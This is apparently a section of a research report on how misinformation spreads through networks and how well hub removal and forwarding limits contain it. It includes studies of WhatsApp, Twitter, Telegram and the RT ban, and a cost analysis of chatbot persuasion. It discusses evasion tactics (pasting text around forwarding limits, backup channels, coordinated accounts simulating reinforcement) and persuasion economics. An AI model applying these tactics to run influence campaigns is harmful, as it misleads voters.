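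Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, then calculated that more than 99% of the internet's nodes would have to fail at random before it broke up. Their follow-up, *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, covered targeted removal and is the source of the step about lost links in the example above. Their formula for the share of links lost is again the Pareto formula for top shares. In a network like the internet, with a tail exponent of 1.5, removing the best-connected 1% of nodes removes about 22% of the links. *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"* replaced an approximation in their calculation with exact values and found such networks considerably more fragile than they had estimated.

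Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani applied the same idea to vaccination in *Immunization of complex networks*. In their simulated heavy-tailed network, vaccinating the best-connected nodes, about 16% of the total, wiped out the disease. Random vaccination had to cover nearly every node to do the same. On a map of the internet, vaccinating a random 25% of nodes cut the level of infection by less than half.

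Sixteen percent is a lot of accounts to ban, but the share needed falls quickly for things that spread less easily. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's approximate formula gives 7% at the infection rate they simulated and 0.5% at half that rate. The formula evidently underestimates the share, since the simulation needed 16% at the first rate, but it is right that the share falls with the infection rate. Most messages spread weakly, so a platform might need to remove very few accounts to stop them, but many more to stop the rare message that spreads easily.

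### What has to hold for this to work

The fall in R from 3.4 to 0.1 depends on several conditions. The table shows how R changes in the same example when some of them fail or the hubs are different.

| Network (T = 0.05) | R |
|---|---|
| All hubs in place | 3.4 |
| All hubs removed | 0.1 |
| Eight hubs in ten removed | 0.8 |
| Seven hubs in ten removed | 1.1 |
| Hubs have 100 links instead of 200 | 1.1 |
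| Hubs have 50 links instead of 200 | 0.4 |
| Hubs link only to ordinary accounts | 0.9 |

The hubs must stay removed, because each tenth of them contributes about 0.33 to R. If new accounts replace three in ten, R rises back above 1 and large cascades are possible again. The same happens if the platform never finds three in ten. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, notes that targeted strategies are hard to use in practice because people rarely know the whole network. Missing one hub matters most when that hub is very large. *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* reports simulations on an internet map of 6,470 nodes in which sparing only the largest node, which had 1,458 links, made the attack drastically less efficient.

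The links must also be random. In the example, each hub has roughly 67 links to other hubs, about a third of its total, which is why the network has to be very large. If hubs linked only to ordinary accounts, R would be 0.9 and messages would die out even with no hubs removed. *Solvable epidemic model on degree-correlated networks* (2020) gives the general result that R rises as well-connected accounts link more to one another. So it matters whether large channels forward one another's posts, as well as how large they are.

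Finally, the message must spread only through links between accounts. R counts only shares along those links, so it would still be 0.1 if an advertiser paid to show the message to every account in the network.

### One-way channels and capped groups

The formula assumes that messages can pass along a link in both directions, which suits friends or group members better than a Telegram channel and its subscribers. *The role of directionality, heterogeneity and correlations in epidemic risk and spread* (Allard, Moore and colleagues, 2020) gives a version for one-way links, in which an account's contribution to R is the number of links it can receive a message through multiplied by the number it can send one through.

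If a channel forwards posts from 20 others and 200 groups forward posts from it, it contributes 20 × 200 = 4,000. A channel that only writes its own posts contributes zero, however many groups forward them. The RIA Novosti channel forwarded nothing from the other channels in its sample, so deleting it would leave R within that network unchanged.

Deleting the channel would still matter a great deal, because a fifth of that network's forwards started there and its subscribers would lose its posts. R is therefore a poor guide to broadcast channels, whose posts reach subscribers without anyone sharing them.

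Allard and colleagues also point out that following messages forward tends to lead to accounts that receive a lot, while tracing them backward tends to lead to accounts that send a lot. Moderators looking for large sources should therefore trace backward, which is much easier on Telegram than on WhatsApp.

A cap on group size limits how large a hub can be. In the table, halving the hubs' links cuts R by about two thirds, so a cap can achieve much of the reduction that removing hubs would. Removing hubs as well then adds less. When every node had about the same number of links, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that vaccinating the best-connected nodes worked no better than vaccinating at random, and both methods had to cover about 38% of the network.

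WhatsApp differs somewhat because it caps the size of groups but not how many groups a person can join. Removing someone who has joined a hundred public groups could be worthwhile even if removing any single group would achieve little.

### Removing 12 channels from a map of Telegram

In *Bridging Nodes and Narrative Flows*, Shah, Ranka and colleagues (2024) tested the removal of channels from a network of real Telegram channels. They found 46 channels cited as sources in articles from EUvsDisinfo, a European Union fact-checking database, and chose the 13 that ranked highest on a citation index. They collected these channels' messages and linked any two channels when one had forwarded messages from the other. The network contained 1,748 channels and 2,421 links, and a standard clustering algorithm divided it into six communities.

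Shah and colleagues looked for the channels that connect these communities. They scored every channel on how many channels it forwarded from, how well connected its neighbours were, and how densely those neighbours linked to one another. They tried 1,000 weightings of the three measures and kept the one for which removing the top 12 channels thinned out the network most. Removing those 12 raised the average path between channels from 1.579 steps to 1.584 and the number of communities from six to eight. They conclude that removing such channels severely weakens the network.

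The paper's results don't support that claim. The path grew by only 0.3%. The network densities in the paper imply that the removal cut only about 61 of the 2,421 links, or five per channel, so the removed channels were nothing like the hubs in the worked example. The score also conflicts with the paper's description of bridges as channels whose neighbours have few links to one another, because it rises when a channel's neighbours have many. The number of communities depends partly on an algorithm setting that the researchers chose.

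Their own comparison shows that such measures can be misleading. When they removed the channels that forwarded from the most others, the map broke into 228 communities, yet the average path shortened to 1.22 steps. The removed channels included some of the 13 that the researchers had built the map around. Many other channels were therefore probably linked only to one of those 13, and became isolated when it was removed. The average path would then have shortened because it covers only pairs of channels that can still reach each other.

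None of these measures accounts for audience size, so a link to a channel with 50 readers counts as much as a link to one with 500,000. The 12 bridge channels had 5.15 million subscriptions between them, slightly more than the 13 starting channels, and their posts got about three times as many views on average. Removing them might have cut the network's audience enormously while barely changing the map. It might also have cut the audience very little, if most of their subscribers read the same posts in other channels. To find out, the researchers would have needed to know how much the audiences overlapped.

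### When one exposure is not enough

*Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (Tschofenig and Guilbeault, 2025) explains that simple information can spread from a single contact, but people tend to take up risky, costly or unfamiliar behaviour only after several of their contacts have. The standard model of this is sociologist Duncan Watts's threshold model, in which each person adopts a behaviour once a certain fraction of their contacts has. With a threshold of 30%, a person with 3 contacts needs one of them to adopt first, and a person with 200 needs 60.

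*Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal, 2026) gives a formula for R in this model. It is the same as the earlier formula, except that T is now the chance that one contact is enough to activate an account with *k* links. That chance falls as *k* rises, so the accounts that spread messages best in simple contagion are the hardest to activate here.

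If everyone in the worked example has a threshold of 30%, an account with 4 links needs two adopters among its contacts, since one is only 25%, and a hub needs 60. No account responds to a single adopter, so R is 0 and one seed causes no further adoption.

Removing the hubs also removes a third of the other accounts' links. About 80% of these accounts then have three links or fewer, so one adopting contact is enough to make them adopt. R rises from 0 to about 1.1, which means a single seed can start a large cascade. Before the removal, every hub that had not adopted counted as a contact against adopting. Without the hubs, one adopting friend makes up a larger fraction of an account's remaining contacts.

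In *Compounding Vulnerability*, Cachero (2026) found that removing hubs made cascades larger in simulated heavy-tailed networks with 2,000 nodes and an average of 4 links per node. Every node had a threshold of 22%, and each run started from one random node. The average cascade covered 0.28% of the network before Cachero removed the best-connected 10% of nodes and 18.7% afterwards. In a larger set of runs, the averages were 0.86% and 23.1%. None of the 1,000 cascades in that set covered more than a tenth of the network before the removal, but 377 did afterwards, and most of the others died out almost at once.

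To check that the hubs had been acting as barriers, Cachero left them in place but lowered their thresholds so that one adopting contact was enough to make them adopt. The average cascade then covered about 95% of the network. Raising the hubs' thresholds to 50% made no difference, because they were already blocking nearly all spread.

This result appears only under fairly special conditions, with thresholds between about 20% and 26%. At 10%, removing the hubs shrank the average cascade from 90.0% to 42.6%, as in simple contagion, and above 26% cascades stayed tiny with or without the hubs. Networks in which everyone had a similar number of links showed no such jump. In five real networks, including one of Enron's emails, the largest average cascades grew only modestly, from under 0.1% to between 0.8% and 6%.

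Cachero also removed 10% of the nodes (200 of 2,000), a much larger share than the supersharers or top channels a platform might ban, although the effect also appeared at 5%. For messaging apps, a more important assumption is that contacts who stay silent count against a message, as they do in a threshold model. Someone who reads a rumour in one group is unlikely to tally the channels that haven't mentioned it.

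### Forwarding and changing one's mind

Forwarding seems closer to simple contagion, though repeated exposure makes it more likely. Hodas and Lerman (2014), in *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion*, studied sharing on Twitter and Digg, a news-sharing site. Once they accounted for how visible each message was on the screen, the chance that a person would share it rose steadily with the number of exposures. *Testing Propositions Derived from Twitter Studies* also found that the chance rose with repeated exposure, but it fell from about the twentieth exposure.

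The best evidence against a purely simple contagion model, in which each exposure is an independent chance for a message to spread, comes from an experiment in *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017). Students built 39 automated Twitter accounts, which gained about 25,000 followers in total and then promoted eight new hashtags, such as one encouraging flu shots. Many people followed several of the accounts, so the researchers could test whether the number of different sources mattered. A model based on the number of sources fitted the retweets better than the simple model.

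But people did not need several sources before they would retweet. After only a few exposures, they retweeted more often than the best-fitting simple model predicted. Their behaviour looks like a moderate chance of sharing that increases with reinforcement, which produces different results in a model than strict thresholds do. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) gave each person one chance of adopting after a few contacts and a higher chance after more. They compared tightly clustered networks, where friends share friends and reinforce one another, with random networks of the same size. Even under the conditions most favourable to clustering, the clustered networks did better by a 5% margin in only 22% of cases. In most cases, reaching more people mattered at least as much as reinforcement.

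Wan and colleagues did not test hub removal, but their result suggests that the strict thresholds Cachero's finding depends on are a special case. The simple model is probably a good first approximation for forwarding, and removing hubs should reduce the spread if the conditions above hold.

Changing an attitude looks more like complex contagion, though the evidence is thinner. A literature review in *Understanding the Social Mechanism of Cancer Misinformation Spread on YouTube* lists smoking, exercise and antivaccine beliefs among the things that spread this way. Sprague and House (2017), in *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data*, found that a complex contagion model described online fads better than a simple one and correctly predicted when the Ice Bucket Challenge would peak. Joining an online fad is very different from changing one's vote,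 however. Observational data also make it hard to separate influence from similarity, since friends who are already alike often adopt the same things.

If attitudes do spread this way, hubs may be the wrong accounts to remove. In Tschofenig and Guilbeault's simulations, the more reinforcement a behaviour needed, the more it flowed from the edges of a network towards the best-connected people. But they assumed that everyone has equal influence over their contacts, and a news channel that its subscribers have trusted for years may have more influence than a single friend.

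Complex contagion requires reinforcement from several sources that appear separate, but they need not be separate people. Mønsted and colleagues' 39 accounts belonged to one university course and posted in coordination, yet they made it look to their followers as if several people were taking up the same hashtag. An operator who can run many convincing accounts could supply that reinforcement without a hub.

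## What happened when platforms limited forwarding or removed large accounts

WhatsApp can't read its users' messages, so it has mostly made forwarding harder for everyone. Twitter and Telegram have removed particular accounts and channels. People wrote nearly all the content in these cases, so the results are a baseline for judging how well the same measures would work against AI-written content.

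### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp began limiting forwards in July 2018, after mobs in India killed more than two dozen people over false rumours about child kidnappers (Liu et al.). The limit was 20 chats at a time worldwide and five in India, where WhatsApp also removed the quick forward button next to photos and videos (Fortune, 2018). WhatsApp extended the five-chat limit worldwide six months later, and in April 2020 it limited messages already forwarded many times to one chat at a time.

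In 2022, test versions of WhatsApp also limited users to sending any forwarded message to one group at a time, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is enabling new forwarding limits*. Liu and colleagues, writing in 2026, still give five groups as the ordinary limit.

All these rules limit how many chats a user can forward a message to at once, but not the total, because the user can forward it again. In the Indian data that Melo and colleagues collected in 2019, some people had joined more than 300 public groups. Sending a message to 300 groups takes 60 rounds of forwarding at five chats a time and 300 rounds at one. The five-chat limit doesn't affect someone who forwards a message to only four chats. So a rule that applies to everyone mostly slows down the busiest forwarders, provided they forward by hand.

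### What the 70% figure counts

WhatsApp reported that its early limits cut total forwards worldwide by 25%. For the 2020 limit, it reported a 70% fall in "highly forwarded" messages rather than a change in total forwards. TNW published the company's statement on 27 April, about three weeks after the limit began, in *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020).

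The 70% figure covers only messages that had already passed through a long chain of forwards and that someone then forwarded again with the button. Such messages made up only about 6% of forwarded messages (74,037 of 1.16 million) in Liu and colleagues' Indian sample, which was collected some years after the limit began.

A fall of this size could happen without many people deciding against forwarding a message. If users had been sending these messages to an average of 3.3 chats at a time, and the new rule led each of them to send to one chat and stop, the number sent would fall by 70% even though everyone who wanted to forward the message still did so once.

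WhatsApp introduced the limit in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, during a significant increase in forwarding, so some of the fall may have been the end of that surge. The figure also covers only the first few weeks after the change, before users had much time to find ways around the limit.

Users could easily get around the forwarding limits. NDTV's *WhatsApp Claims 70 Percent Reduction in Highly Frequently Forwarded Messages* pointed out that people could still copy a message's text and paste it into as many chats as they liked, and re-uploading a saved video also worked. TNW noted that encryption makes it hard to know how the limits affected misinformation in particular.

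The closest thing to an independent test is a 2024 study of Brazilian political groups by Melo and colleagues, which found that 59% of the duplicates of flagged content had no flag. They concluded that users can easily get around the restrictions. The study didn't compare forwarding before and after the limit, so it doesn't contradict the company's 70% figure, but it suggests that counts of flagged messages miss many copies, at least in political groups. If people re-uploaded more files after April 2020, part of the 70% drop came from people sharing content in a different way rather than sharing less of it.

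### What a limit delays

Melo and colleagues (2019) used a simulation to estimate the effect of forwarding limits. They built a network from 414 public political groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia, linking two groups when they had a member in common. In the simulation, a randomly chosen person sends a message to some of their groups, up to the forwarding limit. Everyone in those groups sees it, and each of them has some chance of forwarding it to their own groups, up to the same limit. This repeats until the message stops spreading or reaches everyone.

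The researchers compared forwarding limits of 5, 20 and 256 chats. Exposure grew fast under all three, and a message could reach the whole network within 60 rounds. Lower limits slowed the spread by about a factor of ten, though the paper's conclusion gives a factor of up to 100 for the lowest limits compared with 256. Very shareable messages could still reach the entire network quickly under these limits.

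This result comes partly from the model's design. In its basic version, nobody loses interest in a message, so a forwarding limit can only delay when everyone has seen it. In real groups, about 80% of images that appeared in at least two groups disappeared within two days. If people stop sharing a message before it has spread far, a delay also reduces how many people see it.

To allow for this, the researchers ran the model again with messages that expire. With the five-chat limit in place and a 10% chance of sharing, a message that lasted 100 rounds still reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds usually reached nearly all of them. They also replaced the rounds with waiting times taken from their data. In India, where messages moved fastest, 60% of users saw the message within 200 minutes under one version of these waiting times. In Indonesia it took more than two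 weeks to reach 80%. A rumour that lasted two days would have had time to spread through the Indian groups despite the limit, but probably not through the Indonesian ones.

Melo and colleagues suggested that platforms use the delay to identify a message while many people have seen it but few have shared it, and then turn off its forwarding. They also proposed temporarily restricting suspect users, particularly during elections, which would add action against a few users to a limit that applies to everyone.

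### Twitter's removal of 70,000 accounts

The largest removal with good data was on Twitter. Two days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter suspended President Donald Trump, and it removed about 70,000 other accounts. In a 2024 paper in Nature, McCabe and colleagues used a panel of more than 500,000 active users to measure what followed.

Misinformation circulated less on Twitter after the platform removed accounts following the January 6 riots, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*. The number of people in the panel sharing QAnon content fell from about 650 before the removals to about 200 two weeks after them. Users who had followed the removed accounts also shared less misinformation. Some people who spread misinformation left Twitter without being suspended, according to Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming Accounts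 After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*.

It is hard to say how much of the drop in misinformation the removals caused. The attack on the Capitol, the suspension of Trump's account and the change of government all happened within two weeks. Claims of a stolen election had less purpose once Joe Biden was in office, and some people may have stopped posting because they were ashamed of the violence or feared prosecution. McCabe and colleagues concluded that the removals reduced misinformation, but they could not establish by how much.

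In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) tried to separate the effect of Twitter's removals from the effect of the news by using Reddit as a comparison. Reddit users saw the same news but did not experience the removals, so a change that appeared only on Twitter probably had something to do with Twitter. The researchers collected 2.9 million tweets from 1,778 Twitter users they had surveyed around the 2020 election, and paired these accounts with Reddit accounts that had behaved similarly beforehand.

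Immediately after the removals, the Twitter users posted more, especially those with strong political views, and linked to more extreme news sites. Over the following year, their links moved back towards the centre. Reddit users linked to less extreme sites immediately after 6 January, and their longer-term trend didn't change. By April 2022, 443 of the 1,778 Twitter accounts had disappeared or stopped posting, and conservatives were more likely to be among them. The study measured the partisanship of links, not their accuracy, so it can't confirm or refute the fall in misinformation.

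Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied what happened afterwards to the accounts around the removed ones. In *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, they analysed over 400 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from February 2020 to December 2022 and sorted the accounts into 25 communities according to who retweeted whom.

The odds that a vaccine tweet came from the community that included Trump's account dropped to 14% of what earlier trends predicted, and were still only 36% of the prediction in the period from March 2021. But the odds for two neighbouring right-wing communities, one of influencers and one of commentators, were 3.6 and 2.7 times what the trends predicted, and their tweets got more retweets per follower.

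The same thing happened with vaccine sceptics. From March 2021, Twitter removed accounts that kept posting medical misinformation after several warnings. Afterwards, the best-known American sceptics produced a smaller share of vaccine tweets than expected, but the odds that a vaccine tweet came from sceptics in other communities, including a Canadian one and one of doctors, were around five times the expected odds. Sceptical communities together produced about 25% of vaccine tweets before Twitter's policies and about 60% at the end of 2022.

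These figures look like replacement, but other causes could account for part of the change. They are shares, so one community's share rises automatically when another posts less, and the sceptics' share would rise if supporters lost interest once they were vaccinated. Vaccine mandates also arrived during 2021 and presumably angered sceptics more than supporters. Broniatowski and colleagues think an outside event is an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to coincide with Twitter's policies, affect mainly the sceptics and last for nearly two years. Mandates seem to fit that description fairly well. The rise in retweets per follower is harder to explain in these ways, but Broniatowski and colleagues conclude only that the policy looks ineffective, not that it caused the increase.

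The two Twitter results are compatible. McCabe and colleagues studied a panel of users soon after the removals, while Broniatowski and colleagues studied one subject, vaccines, over two years. The removals could have reduced misinformation considerably in January 2021 even if other accounts later replaced the lost vaccine misinformation.

### A ban on two broadcasters

The European Union's ban on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022 is a cleaner natural experiment, because it took effect almost overnight in some countries and not in others. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024) compared Twitter users in five EU countries with users in Britain and Switzerland, which had not yet imposed a ban. It scored 775,616 English-language tweets about the war by whether their wording was closer to that of Russian or Ukrainian government accounts.

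About 4,900 of the 133,276 users had replied to or retweeted the banned outlets. The average pro-Russian slant of these users' tweets fell by 63% from its pre-ban level, compared with 17% among everyone else. But the effect on the first group was clear only in the first week. By the second, it was smaller and no longer distinguishable from zero. The analysis had to stop there because Britain introduced its own ban in the third week. The proportion of these users' tweets that were strongly pro-Russian didn't change significantly even at the start.

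New accounts do not seem to have filled the gap. The number of users posting pro-Russian content grew in the EU, but it grew faster in countries without a ban. Among existing suppliers, the moderately active ones cut back on slanted material, perhaps because they had lost their usual source. The most active ones carried on as before, though a very small number of these may have written more new content than they would have without the ban.

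So the ban mostly affected people who relied on the two outlets for something to share, while the most committed accounts had other material. A plan that treats the largest source as the only one would overlook that material.

### Telegram channels that come back

When Telegram removes a channel, its owner can open another one, so the effect of a removal depends on how many subscribers follow. The best measurement of this comes from criminal channels. *DarkGram* (2024) studied 339 Telegram channels that offered pirated films and software, stolen passwords, hacking tools or fake social media engagement, and reported all of them to Telegram with evidence. Telegram removed 64, or 19%.

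Of those 64 channels, 52 had posted a link to a replacement. A median of 43.8% of followers had moved within a week. Only a channel's administrators can see who follows it, so the 43.8% figure presumably comes from comparing follower counts, and some of the new channel's followers may never have followed the old one.

The paper also gives recovery rates by type of channel, with the highest for hacking tools (65.3%) and leaked passwords (51.7%). These rates deserve little weight because Telegram removed only two hacking channels and, according to the paper's breakdown, none of the 64 removals were leaked-password channels.

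If all 339 channels had been the same size, the removals would have cut their combined audience by 19% at first, and by about 12% after a week, once followers had moved to the replacements. The true loss was probably larger, because most of the removed channels came from the categories with the biggest audiences. Still, most of the remaining audience was there because Telegram left 275 channels alone, and only some of it because followers moved.

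News readers may be less determined to find a removed channel's replacement than people who follow a piracy channel for the next film. VChK-OGPU, a Russian news channel that published leaks from the country's police and security services, had 1.1 million subscribers when it disappeared in April 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Telegram Accused of Removing Popular News Channel at Russia’s Request* (2025). Its owners already had a backup channel, where they announced what had happened. By October their new channel had about 350,000 followers, 32% of the old number, and then Telegram blocked that one too, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Telegram removes channel known for sharing police leaks for doxxing and extortion* (2025).

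The share of their audience that the owners lost after the first removal depends on how quickly the new channel grew. Over those six months, they lost 68% if all 350,000 people joined at once, or an average of about 84% if people joined at a steady rate. One channel isn't enough to establish a typical loss, but even the lower figure is larger than the 56% loss in the criminal channels.

In the previous section's worked example, R stayed slightly above 1 when hubs kept half their original links. Removed channels that regain 44% of their followers within a week may therefore leave the network close to the threshold, where a somewhat more shareable message could still spread widely. Removing a channel's backups at the same time would probably help more than removing more small channels, because the owner would then have no easy way to tell subscribers where to go.

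Banning whole communities has worked somewhat better on Reddit, and few people left the site. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) cites studies in which about 15% of affected users left for good after a wave of bans in 2020 and about 20% became inactive after an earlier wave in 2015. Buntain and Snegovaya count the 2015 bans, which targeted racist and fat-shaming communities, among those that did limit such content.

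Broniatowski and colleagues attribute the difference to how the platforms work. Reddit's content sits inside separate communities, so closing one cuts off the usual routes by which its content spreads. On Twitter anyone can retweet anyone, so content nearly always has another path. They place Facebook in between, where results are mixed. An internal company study found that a mass removal reduced the spread of hateful content to specific audiences, but other studies of Facebook's measures found no effect on the amount of content, engagement, or both. By this reasoning Telegram should be closer to Twitter, because any chat can normally forward from any public channel.

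### The baseline and its costs

When a platform removes a large account that posts human-written content, the account probably loses between half and two thirds of its audience, and the loss lasts for months if it has to start again. The total amount of similar content falls by much less, and in the EU case the fall had faded by the second week. By WhatsApp's own count, its limits cut all forwarding by about a quarter. Nobody outside the company has measured how much of that was misinformation.

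Forwarding limits also burden ordinary users differently than account removals do. Liu and colleagues' fact-checker labelled 1,149 heavily forwarded items as harmless, including greetings, religious messages, local news and advertisements, and 628 as misinformation, hate speech or propaganda. A limit on heavily forwarded messages therefore slows the spread of nearly two harmless items for every harmful one, but users can still forward them to one chat at a time.

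Measures that apply to everyone can also affect accurate content more than the content they target. Caesmann and colleagues cite a study of the prompts Twitter used around the 2020 US election to discourage people from sharing misinformation. Sharing of more factual news fell by more than sharing of misinformation.

Suspending an account removes everything it posts. The median Twitter superspreader, as described earlier, shared about 13 other links for every link to an untrustworthy site. Removals can also serve people other than the platform's users. When the Telegram channel VChK-OGPU disappeared, 1.1 million people lost a source of leaks about the Russian police. Its owners said that Telegram had acted on requests from Russian prosecutors, the security service FSB and the state media regulator. Telegram denied this and said that the owner had deleted the channel, possibly after someone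 else gained access to it.

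## What AI changes in the cost and effect of persuasion

AI mainly makes messages cheaper to produce, while forwarding limits and account removals make it more expensive to get them seen. How much a campaign gains from AI depends on whether production or distribution cost more to begin with, and on how many of the people who see a message change their minds.

### The cost of changing one mind

*Generation cost* is what it costs to produce a message, divided by the number of people who see it. In a conversation it includes the time of whoever writes the replies. *Exposure cost* is what it costs to get one person to see the message or answer it. The *effect* is the increase in the share of exposed people who hold the intended view, so an effect of 5 points means 5 more supporters for every 100 people exposed. Then

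**cost per person persuaded = (generation cost + exposure cost) / effect**

Suppose a campaign spends $1,000 making a video and pays 5 cents a view to show it to 100,000 people. Making the video costs 1 cent per viewer, so the total is 6 cents per viewer. If the video persuades one viewer in 1,000, each persuaded person costs $0.06 / 0.001 = $60. If AI makes the video for free, that cost falls only to $50.

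Now suppose the campaign pays $2 to get someone to start a chat and $8 for a person to conduct it, and one chat in 20 persuades someone. The campaign then spends $200 per person persuaded. If AI conducts the chats for free, that falls to $40, a saving of 80%, compared with 17% for the video.

The production cost per person also depends on audience size. A $200 picture costs 0.02 cents per person if a million people see it, but $1.92 per person in a WhatsApp group of 104 members, the median size in the Uttar Pradesh sample. A hub's audience is so large that the generation cost per person is negligible, so cheap generation is worth most to people who don't have a hub.

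A low price also doesn't help if the message doesn't work. J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* summarises a field experiment, published in 2012, in which automated phone calls cost about 5 cents each. The calls neither raised turnout nor won the candidate any votes, so there was no finite cost per person persuaded.

### What a chatbot conversation costs

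*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to put real numbers into the formula. In two experiments, 10,417 people either watched a persuasive video, chatted with an AI that argued for the same position, or did something unrelated. The first experiment used a three-minute video of a teacher talking about undocumented students. The second used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

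The chatbots ran on two versions of Anthropic's Claude model and were about as persuasive as the videos. In the first experiment, both raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 points, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

The researchers then spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to the chatbot, and 55 people wrote it at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.63, plus about 5 cents for running the model. With a lasting effect of 5 points, each persuaded voter cost $74. Offering people $1 to chat lowered this to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, lowered it to $48. The estimate for ordinary campaign advertising was $100 per persuaded voter.

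Nearly all of the $3.68 went to finding someone willing to talk. Generation was only 5 cents of it, so making generation free would have lowered the $74 to $73.

The advertisement offering $1 reached 8,253 people but produced only 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages, a rate under 1%. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific is cheaper but has only about 110,000 active American users, enough for about 5,500 votes.

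The comparison with advertising depends on two assumptions that favour the chatbot. People in a survey have to watch the advertisement, but real viewers often don't pay attention, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain outside the survey. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used 1% for advertisements, because campaigns usually have very small effects, but assumed that chatbots would keep their whole effect.

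There is some reason to treat them differently, since a person who answers a chatbot is at least paying attention. But judging by the transcripts, people recruited through Meta seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than the survey participants. The $53 estimate includes 29 people who stopped after one message, and would be about $73 without them.

The table recalculates the cost per persuaded voter under other assumptions, keeping the prices the same.

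| Share of the survey effect that advertisements keep | Share that chatbots keep | Cost with advertisements | Cost with chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 1% | 14% | $100 | $341 to $526 |
| 14% | 100% | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $341 to $526 |

The chatbot is cheaper only under the researchers' own assumptions, in the top row. If advertisements keep more than about 2% of their survey effect, they are cheaper than every chatbot method, even when the chatbot keeps all of its effect. The price of advertising is also uncertain. Campaign practitioners told the researchers to expect to pay about $50 per thousand views, but Google's data showed $2.70 to $8.10, which would reduce the $100 estimate to between $5 and $16.

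The 2025 estimate is weak evidence that chatbots persuade more cheaply than advertisements, but much better evidence that exposure makes up most of the cost when chatbots do the persuading.

### Newer models beat advertisements and experts

Some newer chatbots have been more persuasive than campaign advertisements, so the finding that chatbots are only as persuasive as advertisements is out of date. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. On immigration, conversations with four of these models raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but the 5.9 is an adjusted result from the earlier study because a technical fault had blanked out the advertisement.

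A 50% larger effect cuts the cost per person persuaded by a third. If the lasting effect grew by the same proportion as the immediate one, the $74 estimate would fall to about $49.

Video advertisements are a modest benchmark because they can't reply to the viewer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people in live conversation. In 18,978 text conversations, participants discussed a political issue or a charity with a partner without knowing whether it was human. The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

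Survey workers moved opinions by 4.7 points compared with a neutral chat, and the debaters by 8.3. AI outperformed the survey workers by 8.2 points and the debaters by 4.6. None of the 275 people whose individual results the researchers estimated did better than the AI average. The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but AI still led by 4.1 points.

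AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims persuaded more, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

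An account that pretends to be a person would reveal that it isn't one by sending 300 words within a second. It would have to slow down and write less, and it would lose most of its lead over an expert, though it would still argue about as well as a coached debater. Software also loses almost nothing by waiting 90 seconds, because it can hold other conversations in the meantime.

In the last of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from talking to a professional canvasser. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

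The saving on labour was even larger. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and their median conversation took 10 minutes, so each conversation cost about £23 even with no gaps between them. That rate was meant to motivate them and is probably well above normal pay, but even at the survey workers' £12 an hour, a 14-minute conversation about politics costs about £2.80. A model costs pennies per conversation. In conversations, then, AI raises the effect by a factor of 1.5 to 3 and cuts the generation cost by a factor of 50 or more.

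Much of the effect fades. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations. At $2.39 to $3.68 per conversation, a lasting effect of 1.9 points works out to $126 to $194 for each person still persuaded months later, even if the effect is as large outside the survey as in it.

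### Why a forwarded message has a smaller effect

These gains come from conversation, which a forwarded message doesn't offer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats as part of three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Some participants read a 200-word message written by an AI model, and others discussed the issue with the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with its GPT-4.5. The messages moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. About 40% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained after a month.

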